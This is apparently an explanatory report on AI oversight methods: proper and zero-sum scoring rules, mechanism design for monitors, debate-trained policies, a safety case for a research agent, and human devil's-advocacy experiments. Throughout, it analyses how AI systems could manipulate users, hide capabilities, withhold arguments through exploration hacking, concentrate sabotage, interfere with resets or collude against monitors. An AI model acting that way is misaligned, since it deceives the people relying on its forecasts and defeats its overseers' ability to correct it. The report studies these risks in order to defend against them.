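Hudson proves that with at least two advisers who know the same things, the town takes its preferred action in every equilibrium. Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with this property must be zero-sum. The town must be able to rank any two forecasts, even when each gives some chance to several good and bad outcomes, but it doesn't have to put numbers on the outcomes. The advisers still have only a weak reason to be accurate about actions the town doesn't take, but the town can strengthen it by choosing at random among the actions it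 finds acceptable.

A toy experiment supports the theory. Hudson trained models to forecast eight outcomes for each of eight actions. Models trained alone learned to steer the simulated user towards predictable actions, and became less accurate across all the actions. For models trained with the zero-sum reward, accuracy and the user's benefit both kept rising. The reward also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

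Like debate, this arrangement lets one system gain by correcting the other, but the correction doesn't have to persuade anybody. Debaters rewarded according to the judge's verdict both recommended the worse flood plan, because the judge rarely understood the sediment damage it would cause. Competing forecasters would gain by predicting that damage, even if nobody in the town understood the explanation. However, training would reward those predictions only if the developer saw enough such plans carried out and measured the damage.

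Hudson's proof also depends on the forecasters having the same information. Suppose they agree that one programmer has a 72% chance of finishing on time. Alice gives the other programmer a 50% chance, but Bob knows the true figure is 70%. If Bob reports 70%, the manager hires the first programmer and the forecasters tie. If he reports 73%, the manager hires the second, and Bob beats Alice by 0.04 − 0.0009, or about 0.039. The reward still worked in Hudson's experiments when models made slightly different predictions, but a proof for forecasters with different information remains future work.

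### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can influence events even when nobody uses it to choose between listed actions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast. If the system announces a probability *p*, the actual probability becomes

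*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be exactly right. But under squared error, the system gets its best score by exaggerating the danger and announcing that a run is certain. This announcement raises the actual probability of a run to 94.6%, so the expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the accurate forecast of 10%.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate when forecasts influence events. For yes-or-no questions, developers can design scoring rules that make the error as small as they like, provided they can bound the forecast's influence. But these rules penalize the same error very differently at different probabilities. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error as small as developers like. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative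 Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

Another approach is to train the system on each set of results as if its forecast had not affected them, then repeat the process. In the bank example, training would settle at 10% if the starting forecast were below 60%, and at 90% if it were above. Both forecasts are accurate, but only the lower one is good for the bank, so a developer who wants it has to choose the starting forecast carefully.

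A counterfactual oracle avoids the incentive to influence events because, as Everitt and colleagues explain, its reward depends on what would have happened if nobody had read its answer. A developer could withhold some forecasts at random and score only those. This method works for forecasts of events such as bank runs, but it can't test a plan that the town would adopt only on the system's advice.

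Asking for a separate forecast for each action also limits this influence, but only if the actions are specific enough. In Hudson's example, a professor is choosing a restaurant. If the forecasts don't specify the meal, a system can still influence what the professor orders by predicting that the professor won't enjoy the meal.

### Advisers that also act

The discussion so far has assumed that advisers care only about their pay. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Boutilier designed scoring rules for human experts who have a stake in the decision. An AI system may have preferences that its developer doesn't know about, and it may carry out the plan itself.

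In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study such systems using mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people with private information and their own interests. They require an agent both to report honestly and to act as told. Deterring lying and disobedience separately isn't enough, because an agent might gain only by combining them. For example, it could hide its ability to open a dam's floodgates, receive looser restrictions as a result, and then open the gates.

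A reward can depend only on what the developer can measure. If the developer observes the state of the world but not the agent's action, the developer can use scores to learn what the agent believes, but not what it wants or can do. When the developer cannot measure the outside world, agents can sometimes check each other's reports.

Suppose two AI systems inspect a dam site, and both want the dam built regardless of what they find. If the site is safe, both see good signs. If it is unsafe, one of them, chosen at random, sees a bad sign and the other sees a good one. Safe and unsafe sites are equally common, so a system that sees a good sign estimates a two-thirds chance that the other saw one too. A system that sees a bad sign knows that the other saw a good one. The developer scores each report as a forecast of the other system's report.

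| What the system saw | Expected score if honest | Expected score if lying |
|---|---|---|
| Good sign | 5/9 | 3/9 |
| Bad sign | 9/9 | 7/9 |

In both cases, a system gains 2/9 by reporting honestly. The rest of the reward cancels the systems' preference for building and keeps them from departing from the resulting decision. The developer can then have them build only when both report a good sign, without waiting to see whether the dam holds. But the developer must know what a system would believe after each possible observation and be able to make penalties as large as necessary. The theorem guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium, so it doesn't rule out collusion.

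Competition can also correct biases directly. Suppose two systems each set the water level in a reservoir, and both levels should match the weather. One system prefers a level 4 metres too low and the other 4 metres too high. Bergemann and colleagues make each system's reward depend on the gap between the two levels. At equilibrium, the gap reveals how biased the systems are, so the developer doesn't have to decide which one is right, as a debate judge would. The rewards also cancel most of the bias. With one setting of the rewards, each level is off by only 0.4 metres, and the developer can make the error as small as they like. The method works only if the developer knows how one system's bias depends on the other's, for example, that the two are always equal and opposite.

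### How much power to give a weaker overseer

A debate judge assesses arguments about an action. Bergemann and colleagues instead consider a weak monitor that can't tell which action is right but can detect a stronger system's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. The monitor may be biased too. It can approve or block the stronger system, limit its permitted actions, or set its rewards.

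In one example, the right action is a number between 0 and 1. The stronger system is either unbiased or aims 0.3 too high, and the monitor's preferred action is always 0.1 too high. The table shows the user's expected squared error.

| Monitor's power | Stronger system biased 5% of the time | Stronger system biased 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or block | 0.0045 | 0.045 |
| Limit the permitted actions | 0.0057 | 0.033 |
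| Set the rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The user does best with a monitor that can only approve or block when the stronger system is rarely biased. If the stronger system is often biased, the monitor's ability to correct it matters more than the monitor's own bias.

The user can do better still by giving the monitor a fixed menu of rewards, one for each bias it might report in the stronger system. If the monitor misreports that bias, the stronger system will sometimes take an extreme action that the monitor dislikes far more than the right one. The monitor therefore reports truthfully, and the stronger system takes the right action almost every time. The user only needs to know how large the monitor's own bias could be. But the proof assumes that the monitor detects the stronger system's bias perfectly and that both systems' preferences have a simple known form.

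### What results can't settle

Some results arrive too late to train on, so a developer could instead reward advisers for an early sign of success, such as a dam passing its first inspection. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists such proxies among the known fixes, alongside random choice and zero-sum scoring. But advisers would then recommend dams that pass their first inspection, even if some would fail 30 years later.

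Rare disasters also have little effect on scores. Under squared error, rounding a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapse down to zero adds only 0.001², or one millionth, to the adviser's expected loss. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of zero incurs an infinite loss, but only if the dam collapses.

The town sees only the chosen plan's results, and perhaps not all of them. If nobody measures the sediment damage, an adviser who gets a share of the measured benefits has no reason to consider it.

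When results do arrive, people may disagree about what they are worth. A share in the project pays according to someone's valuation, so the adviser will favour the interests of whoever sets it. Hudson's arrangement requires less, but it still assumes that the town can rank the forecasts consistently. The majority preferences of Ana, Ben and Chloe among the dam, the levee and moving the houses form a cycle, so the town can't use them to identify a best plan, even with accurate forecasts. The town can reward advisers for predicting how many homes a dam will flood, but it still has to decide how much losing those homes matters.

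## Training an agent to act on debate verdicts

A developer can reward an agent both for its results and for a judge's approval. Sukovic and Radanovic trained their system for treating sepsis this way, rewarding it based on whether patients lived and whether a judge thought the evidence supported each treatment.

### A reward made of outcomes and verdicts

The system learned from the hospital records of 18,585 patients. Sukovic and Radanovic divided each stay into four-hour steps, about 13 per patient on average. At each step, the record gives 44 facts about the patient, such as age, heart rate and platelet count, and the system chooses among 25 treatments. Each treatment combines one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The five doses of each include zero.

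The outcome reward is 15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies, with smaller amounts along the way for changes in organ failure and blood lactate. Sukovic and Radanovic first trained a baseline policy on outcomes alone. They then trained other policies on a mixed reward:

reward = (1 − λ) × outcome + λ × debate.

The debate part is 5 when a treatment wins its debate against the baseline policy's treatment, −5 when it loses, and 0 when the two tie. Only outcomes count when λ is 0, and only verdicts count when λ is 1.

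The effect of λ is easy to underestimate because the agent receives a reward for the patient's outcome only once but a reward for a debate at every step. With λ at 0.5, survival instead of death adds 15 to the total reward and winning a debate instead of losing it adds 5, so three such wins add as much as the patient's survival.

| λ | Gain from a survival instead of a death | Gain from a win instead of a loss in one debate | Verdicts worth one life |
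|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1 |

These figures leave out the smaller rewards along the way and a slight discount on later rewards. The exchange rate does no harm while the judge favours the treatments that keep patients alive, but it matters when the judge prefers a treatment that looks well supported and works less well. Sukovic and Radanovic advise developers to assess the judge's accuracy before choosing λ.

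The debaters are separate from the system that chooses treatments, and their reward depends only on the verdict. This avoids having a critic that benefits when treatment fails, since neither debater gains from a patient's death.

### Where the correct answer came from

Sukovic and Radanovic trained the judge, a small neural network, to tell which treatments are justified. They assumed that a human judge would always prefer the treatment the clinician had given, instead of asking doctors to compare treatments. They paired each recorded treatment with one of the other 24, chosen at random, and labelled the clinician's treatment as the justified one. The judge learned from these pairs while seeing only 6 of the 44 facts.

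This assumption turns a question about what to do back into a question with a correct answer. It lets the experimenters measure accuracy, but accuracy here means agreement with one clinician. A better treatment that the clinician didn't think of counts as unjustified, as does one that a second clinician would have preferred. Sukovic and Radanovic acknowledge that preferences from several people would vary more.

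The outcome reward also includes a value judgment. It is the same for every patient who survives, so it can't reflect whether a patient would accept a higher risk of death to avoid aggressive treatment.

The random alternatives also made many of the comparisons easier to judge than real disagreements between doctors. A random alternative might be a very large dose for a patient who needs none. The judge found the comparisons harder when the alternatives were at most one dose level away from the clinician's choice. Doctors who disagree are presumably more likely to differ by one dose level than by four.

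### What training against an opponent adds

Debaters in this experiment can't lie. Each reveals three true facts from the patient's record and influences the judge only by choosing which ones. A debater can still mislead the judge through this choice. For instance, low blood pressure might seem to justify more fluid until the other debater reveals how much the patient has already received.

Sukovic and Radanovic compared several ways of choosing the six facts. SHAP, a standard method for explaining a model's decisions, ranks facts by how much each contributed to the decision. Another system learned, without an opponent, to pick whatever facts would make the judge favour a given treatment. The debaters learned by arguing against an opponent. The researchers then attacked each trained system by freezing it and training a new opponent to convince the judge of the wrong treatment.

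| How the facts were chosen | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 65% | not tested |
| By SHAP | about 70% | not tested |
| By a system trained alone | nearly 90% | 38% |
| By systems trained in debate | nearly 90% | about 85% |

The rise from 65% to nearly 90% came from a test in which a single system chose all six facts to support the clinician's treatment and nobody argued for the alternative. A developer who doesn't know the right treatment can't arrange this. The 85% figure is a better guide to debate, because each side in that test had three facts to reveal and the attacker had trained specifically to win.

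The system trained alone did no worse than the debaters when unopposed, but when an attacker argued against it, the judge's accuracy fell below chance. Having to reveal its three facts before the attacker replied may have put the system at a disadvantage, though a version that took turns with the attacker did even worse. Training alone rewards facts that look convincing when the judge sees nothing else, so the system had no incentive to choose facts that would remain convincing after a reply, as the debaters did.

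Shorter debates worked about as well. The judge was right about 59% of the time with four random facts and almost 90% of the time with four well-chosen ones.

The researchers also tried rewarding debaters based on the difference between the judge's scores for the two treatments, instead of on wins and losses. Irving and colleagues had proposed graded scores to discourage losing debaters from gambling on dramatic claims. In this experiment, graded scores made little difference without an attacker and slightly lowered accuracy with one. But this is a weak test of the idea, because debaters who can only reveal true facts have few ways to gamble.

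### What the trained policies learned

The policies chose the same treatment as the baseline less often as verdicts gained weight, 49% of the time with λ at 0.25 and 35% with λ at 1. When the choices differed, the judge favoured the policy trained with debate more often as λ rose. Giving verdicts more weight lowered performance somewhat, though Sukovic and Radanovic found that even the policy trained on verdicts alone stayed competitive.

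"Performance" here is an estimate, because no patient received a treatment the system chose. The researchers used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to past patients whose clinicians acted as the new policy would have. Such estimates are least reliable for treatments that clinicians seldom gave, which is where a new policy would change the most. Death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those the policies recommended. That is encouraging, but it may also be because unusually sick patients received unusual doses.

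Sukovic and Radanovic wanted to know how much the judge lost by seeing only six facts, so they trained another judge on all 44 and used it to train a second set of policies. The second set agreed with the clinicians' choices about as often as the policies trained on debates did. It had somewhat better estimated outcomes, and the gap seemed to widen as λ rose. Six well-chosen facts therefore gave the judge most, but not all, of the information it could use.

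The policy trained on verdicts alone may have done well because it learned to imitate clinicians. The judge had learned to prefer whatever clinicians did, and around 94% of these patients survived under the clinicians' care, so a policy that imitates them will do reasonably well without any information about outcomes. A town deciding on its first dam could not rely on imitation in this way, because it has no record of 18,585 earlier expert decisions.

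Another obstacle is deciding what debaters may offer as evidence. A patient's record provides a ready-made list of 44 facts, but few other decisions come with such a list. Sukovic and Radanovic suggest that debaters in other settings could cite earlier attempts at the task or passages of text. A debate about a language model's actions would need evidence of this kind.

### A safety case for an AI research agent

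A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one for the research agent described earlier, which works in an isolated data centre while debates assess each of its actions. They wanted to find out what a developer would have to show before trusting an agent trained this way, so many of the details are hypothetical. They focused mainly on sabotage, such as faking results or slipping false claims into a research paper.

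Their argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays this well gives a wrong answer in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays below a fixed limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. An agent that errs no more often than ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The agent answers questions such as which rule a program should use to store earlier text. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements, and they define honesty as giving correct answers.

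Much of the argument depends on that exclusion. Three of the four claims refer to an error rate, and on a question of values nothing counts as an error until the developer has chosen a standard. If the standard is what most residents would vote for, the safety case could at best show that the agent rarely departs from the majority, which would give no assurance to the minority.

### Whether the agent has held back its best arguments

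A developer can't establish the first claim just by watching the debaters until they stop improving, because a capable system might influence its own training by never trying certain strategies. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Suppose Bob knows an objection that would win many debates, but he doesn't want people to learn of it. If he never raises it, training never rewards it. His results level off, and the developer wrongly concludes that he has learned to play as well as he can.

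Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. They don't know how to obtain such guarantees but offer several ideas. A developer could train another model to predict how much a debater would gain by exploring further. A trusted model could produce many attempts at the same argument, and the best would show what the debater ought to have found by now. Or the developer could stop training Alice while continuing to train Bob, and if Alice's reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back.

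The last idea resembles the attack on the sepsis debaters, which exposed weaknesses in the system that had trained alone. But those attackers were small networks with no incentive to withhold arguments. If Bob is a copy of the same language model as Alice, both may avoid the same arguments, and further training wouldn't reveal this. Buhl and colleagues expect developers will also need new methods for examining a model's internal workings.

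This approach has the advantage that the developer doesn't have to define scheming or detect it directly, only to show that the debaters are pursuing the reward as hard as they can. That helps only if the reward is right. On a question of values, a debater that has explored every winning strategy will have learned to appeal to the judge's prejudices as well as to make good arguments, so better exploration would make the advice worse.

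### Whether good play leads to right answers

Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues support the second claim by comparing debate with an imaginary procedure, *M*. This procedure would list every possible argument and counterargument, and have people, or a model that imitates them, judge the end of every line of argument. Running *M* would take far too much work. The developer would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as *M*, and then argue that *M* is usually right.

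The proof relies on prover-estimator debate, which gives no answer when small errors could change the conclusion. Getting no answer is usually safe in a research centre, because the developers can wait or ask a different question.

The argument that *M* is usually right faces several difficulties. One is that some knowledge comes from long experience and is hard to set out step by step. Buhl and colleagues give the example of research taste, the sense of which projects are worth pursuing. An experienced engineer might likewise distrust a dam site for reasons that are hard to explain but worth heeding.

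A debater could also change a word's meaning between parts of an argument. Suppose Alice argues that a dam is "safe" because it is unlikely to collapse, and that the town should build whatever is "safe" for its residents. Each part might satisfy a different judge, even if the dam would ruin the town's drinking water. *M* wouldn't catch this if people judged only the final, smallest claims. Some protocols catch it by letting a debater question an opponent about earlier statements, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. The trick seems more dangerous with value-laden words such as "fair", "harm" and "benefit", whose meanings people already dispute, than with technical terms that have agreed definitions.

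The people who judge these claims must also not share serious biases, because training averages out only random mistakes. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be among the hardest parts of the case, even in AI research, where they think moral and emotional bias matters less than elsewhere. They suggest comparing people's judgements with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but warn that the results may not carry over to questions nobody can check. They also suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. In a decision about values, debaters might then block the questions the town most needs to discuss.

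In practice a model would judge most debates in place of people, and it would have to imitate their judgement accurately. A capable model might misrepresent that judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. The developer could try to show that the model isn't capable of this, but Buhl and colleagues doubt that this will remain possible as judge models improve.

Experimental evidence on this kind of work is so far discouraging. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that debate was little or no better than a single AI judge at detecting sabotaged research.

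### What retraining can repair

An agent that behaved well in training may meet unfamiliar situations once deployed, or may only have been pretending to behave well. To support the third claim, Buhl and colleagues would keep training the agent during deployment. If it started to misbehave, it would lose debates, and training would correct it.

By then it has already taken some bad actions, so the method suits only a low-stakes setting. The condition has a mathematical form. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions before the next update, and *T* the total number of decisions. If the agent also errs in a fraction ε′ of cases even when it plays well, its total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned agent, grows no faster than

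ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*.

Dividing by *T* gives the average loss per decision:

ρ*k*/√*T* + ρε′.

The first term is the loss incurred while training catches up, and it shrinks as decisions accumulate, but the second term doesn't shrink. Suppose a bad decision wastes at most an hour of a researcher's time, and ε′ is 1 in 1,000. Ignoring constants, the second term is then 3.6 seconds per decision, which is negligible. If a bad decision could do harm equivalent to losing 10 million hours, the second term would be 10,000 hours per decision.

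For a town that builds only one dam, *T* is 1 and the first term can't shrink. Retraining the adviser after the dam fails might protect the next town, but it's too late to protect this one.

### How many bad actions it takes

For the fourth claim, the developer must estimate how many bad actions successful sabotage would require. Buhl and colleagues call this number *Z* and assume the worst about each one, because they have no good way to tell which errors the debates will miss.

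Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a 12-hour run, ε is 1 in 1,000, and sabotage takes five bad actions. The agent then averages one bad action per run. If errors occur independently, the chance of five or more in a run is only about 0.4%. But an agent that wants to sabotage the research wouldn't spread its errors evenly. It could behave perfectly in four runs and take five bad actions in the fifth, which would keep the same average but raise the chance of sabotage in a given run to 20%.

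The developer can lower this chance by reducing ε or by making sabotage require more steps. Repeated debates about the finished paper serve the second purpose, since a false paper has to survive all of them. Resetting the data centre after each run keeps the agent from continuing an earlier plot. Buhl and colleagues note that this could fail if the agent interferes with the reset, or if separate runs coordinate without communicating, which is possible because copies of one model can predict what the others will do.

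The claim is false when *Z* is 1. An average error rate doesn't identify which actions are bad, and chances to cause a disaster may be rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 offers such a chance, and the agent takes it every time but otherwise behaves well. Its error rate is 1 in 10,000, which is a tenth of the limit.

The setting has to remain as the developers described it. Someone must keep the data centre isolated, carry out the resets and continue the training, and Buhl and colleagues suggest regular outside checks that this is being done. Online training may also make the agent more capable, so an act of sabotage that once took five steps could later take two.

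A second copy of the model talks directly to the developers and helps them choose and design research projects, but it can't run code. It could do harm by persuading researchers to give it more freedom, giving them misleading advice, or making them depend on it too much. Buhl and colleagues leave the fourth claim, as it applies to this copy, to a separate argument. An AI system advising a town on a dam would be more like this copy than like the agent in the data centre, because its influence would come through the people it advised.

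### Extending the argument to high stakes

Buhl and colleagues accept that the third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes settings, where a small number of actions can cause great harm. They think some important work could still take place in a low-stakes setting. Early systems with roughly human abilities could do alignment research under careful supervision, and developers could use the results to make later systems safe. But the stakes depend on how people use the research. A subtly flawed paper may do a great deal of damage once developers rely on it to train a more powerful system, even if it does little before then.

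For actions that are dangerous in themselves, Buhl and colleagues have one idea that involves debating candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. The agent could propose many actions, and training could keep the error rate low among the proposals, where mistakes are still harmless. If each of three proposed plans had a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, and the flaws were independent, all three would be flawed in only one case in a million. But if one mistaken belief caused all three flaws, the chance would still be 1%. Someone would also have to recognise which plan was sound. Buhl and colleagues think this approach may repair the third claim but would only partly repair the fourth.

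Developers could also reuse the tools they would need against exploration hacking. If a method can find situations in which a model would behave differently, developers could train the model on those situations before it meets them in use. This might replace some of the protection that retraining provides in a low-stakes setting.

Buhl and colleagues also suggest that people may make fewer mistakes on the most serious questions, so the remaining errors would be minor. That may be true of obvious dangers, but it seems less likely for rare disasters, whose risks people find hard to estimate. On questions of value, high stakes may even deepen disagreement, as when some residents would lose their homes and others might lose their lives.

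How much weight to put on such ideas depends partly on how hard the underlying problem is. In August 2026, Irving, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI alignment. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning superhuman systems is probably "beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

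Yudkowsky's objection is about institutions as well as mathematics, and the safety case depends on both. Even a correct proof about debate would protect nobody if a company under competitive pressure stopped resetting the data centre, or moved the agent to higher-stakes work because it had done well so far. Requiring outside checks addresses this only if the checkers can make the company comply.

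The sketch aims to align only an agent slightly more capable than people, in one restricted setting, rather than any superhuman system. Buhl and colleagues concede that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. They hope that developers can combine it with independent evidence, such as tests that tempt the agent to misbehave and studies of its internal workings, so that a flaw in one argument wouldn't necessarily defeat the overall case. The combination adds less if the arguments aren't independent, and they may not be, because an agent capable of deceiving the judges in a debate might also recognise a test.

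## Experiments in which people debate plans before choosing

Decades before anyone proposed debate between AI systems, management researchers began testing whether people choose better plans after arguing over them. Participants faced business decisions that, like a town's choice between a dam and a levee, had no correct answer to check against.

### Attacking a plan or defending a rival

The researchers mostly studied two procedures. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup attacks a proposed plan and the assumptions behind it, without offering an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, a second side builds a counterplan from opposite assumptions, and each side defends its own plan. Devil's advocacy resembles the AI designs with one plan and a critic, while dialectical inquiry resembles those with rival plans. Either procedure can end with the group writing a final plan that neither side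 proposed, instead of a judge naming a winner.

Mason introduced dialectical inquiry in 1969, in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, as a planning technique meant to expose a plan's assumptions and suggest more relevant ones. The first trial was at a company whose top executives had split into two camps with almost opposite ideas about how to run it. They had to decide before anyone could test those ideas. Mason presented the case for each side, then asked the executives to write a new plan.

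Mason showed that every figure in typical operating data, such as profit and return on investment, could support either plan, although the executives had thought they were arguing about the company's figures. A fall in profits, for instance, might mean that a company should cut its prices or that it should leave the market. This is a difficulty for AI debate, which relies on narrowing a dispute to something the judge can check. A judge could have confirmed all the company's figures and still had no reason to prefer either plan.

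Emshoff and Mitroff later turned the method into a series of steps. Participants list the assumptions behind each plan, negate them, and reexamine the data to see whether it would support a plan built on the opposite assumptions. They then rate each assumption for importance and certainty, agree on an acceptable set, and build the final plan on it. Field studies generally reported that such methods helped managers structure messy problems. But the studies didn't compare these methods with other procedures, so the managers might have done as well without them.

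### Comparisons with consensus groups

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of MBA students analyse a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus, in which members work towards agreement without an assigned opposition. Management teachers and researchers then rated each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy scored higher than consensus groups on both measures. Dialectical inquiry also led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy.

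*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) reports a similar comparison with middle managers. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again led to better decisions than consensus, but this time neither was better than the other. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using either procedure produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, while consensus groups showed no significant gain.

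Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found neither devil's advocacy nor dialectical inquiry superior to the other. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), its main finding was that individuals who had faced a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who hadn't. A committee that has to answer a critique may respond differently from a person who reads one.

Results from individual studies are mixed. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups using devil's advocacy considered more alternatives and made better choices. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups and found that those using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. Their finding on assumptions reversed the 1986 result. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches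 used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments favoured devil's advocacy.

Part of this split may come from how the experimenters defined dialectical inquiry. In 1978, Cosier and colleagues had 108 business students manage a simulated shop. Some read a plan and a critique of it, others read a plan and a counterplan, and others read a single plan from an expert. The students who read the critique made more profit than the other two groups in all three simulated markets. But nobody argued, so the experiment left out the exchange that Mason considered essential. The students were much like the judge in an AI debate, who reads others' arguments, except that an AI debate would also include replies.

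### Scoring a plan nobody will carry out

In the experiments by Schweiger and colleagues, a "better decision" meant one that experts rated more highly. The experts never saw anyone carry out the plans, but they could still notice a missing competitor or an unsupported assumption, so their ratings probably measure something real. However, a group that has spent an hour answering objections has also practised defending its plan, and it may write a more convincing report even if the plan is no better.

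Simulated businesses provide a partial check because the profit from each decision can be measured, but they haven't settled which procedure is better. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) used a business game with students and experienced managers, and dialectical inquiry left companies in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus, whereas the students in the simulated shop had done better with a critique than with a counterplan. The designers of a game also decide which strategies will succeed in it, and when they score by profit, they choose a definition of success that a real company's owners, staff and neighbours might dispute.

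Expert ratings would be less reliable if developers used them to train AI debaters. Unlike the students and managers, the AI debaters could learn over thousands of attempts what impressed the raters. Developers could still use ratings to test debaters after training.

### Better ratings, less acceptance

Structured conflict often has drawbacks. In the 1986 experiment, members of consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of their group's decision. The middle managers also accepted decisions less readily after structured conflict. Fjermestad (2005), in *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, found a similar pattern in online groups. Members who used dialectical inquiry thought they had evaluated the problem more deeply, but their decisions were no more effective, and they were less willing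 to work together again.

*The Boundaries Extended* is an exception. Its participants were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with either alternative.

How much lower acceptance matters depends on what makes a decision right. If the standard is what a group would accept, lower acceptance counts directly against the decision, whatever experts think of it. Under other standards, it is still a practical problem if the people who dislike a plan have to carry it out. Replacing human advocates with AI debaters might avoid some of the bad feeling, since AI debaters don't have to get along afterwards, but residents who lose their homes to a dam, for example, would have other reasons to reject the decision.

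### Sincere and assigned dissent

A devil's advocate argues on instruction, and the group usually knows it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has studied whether this makes the advocate's dissent less effective. In an early experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view instead of considering new possibilities. Nobody in that experiment knew what the advocate really believed, so in 2001 Nemeth and colleagues varied what participants knew. Some knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and some didn't know. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three forms of devil's advocacy.

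An advocate assigned to argue a position was less useful than someone who had raised it unprompted, even when the advocate believed it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. They may also find it easier to dismiss an objection they know is part of an exercise.

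By this standard, an AI debater assigned to a side is a devil's advocate, and one that picks whichever side will win is hardly more sincere. But Nemeth and colleagues measured how well dissent stimulated other people's thinking, and an AI debate can succeed without doing that if the judge only has to recognise the better of two plans. Losing that stimulation would matter more if people were using the debate to come up with their own plan.

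In the management experiments, the structure of the meetings might have improved the decisions, whether or not the disagreement did. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, point out that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry also impose a structure on the meeting.

### When each person knows part of the answer

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested real disagreement on a task with a correct answer. Groups of three students had to choose one of four pilots for long-distance flights. Pilot C had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But the researchers made C look worse by showing each student only six attributes per pilot: three good and three bad for C, and four good and two bad for each of the others. The students had to combine what they knew to discover that C was best.

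The researchers asked for each student's preference before forming the groups, so the disagreements were sincere. They couldn't assign students entirely at random, because few favoured C at the start.

| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong pilot | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and nobody favoured C | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one favoured C | 42 | 62% |
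| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |

Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that didn't, and brought up 71% of the available information instead of 54%. In one group that agreed from the start, the members compared preferences and chose the pilot they all favoured without mentioning any attributes.

Of the 46 groups where nobody had favoured C, 12 chose it anyway. A judge who must pick one of two proposals can't choose an option that neither debater proposed. If both AI debaters recommend mediocre plans, their arguments may point to a better one, but only a judge who is free to ask for a third plan could act on it.

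The evidence for this benefit is fairly weak. Picking one of the four names at random would have been right 25% of the time, and the improvement over 7% was only just statistically significant. When Stasser and Titus introduced this kind of task in 1985, groups set up to disagree did no better than groups set up to agree, finding the right answer 12% of the time compared with 24%. The larger gain in the pilot experiment came from having one member who already favoured C and could defend that choice.

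The answer was also unusually easy to prove once the information was available, because the researchers had picked attributes that people considered about equally important, so counting them was enough. Even then, in a preliminary test, 9 of 71 students who saw all the information chose another pilot. An airline's managers could disagree far more if some cared most about experience and others about how a pilot treats the crew.

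### An AI devil's advocate in the room

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) added an AI system to a similar task. In the study, 138 online groups of three people each chose among three candidates for a university post. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most attributes rated "exceptional", but each person's information pointed to a different candidate.

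In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation without seeing the ratings. After each message, it scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member to speak, and playing devil's advocate by raising an alternative when agreement seemed to be coming too soon. It sent the highest-scoring intervention if its score was above 70. Some groups received these messages together, while in others each member received them privately.

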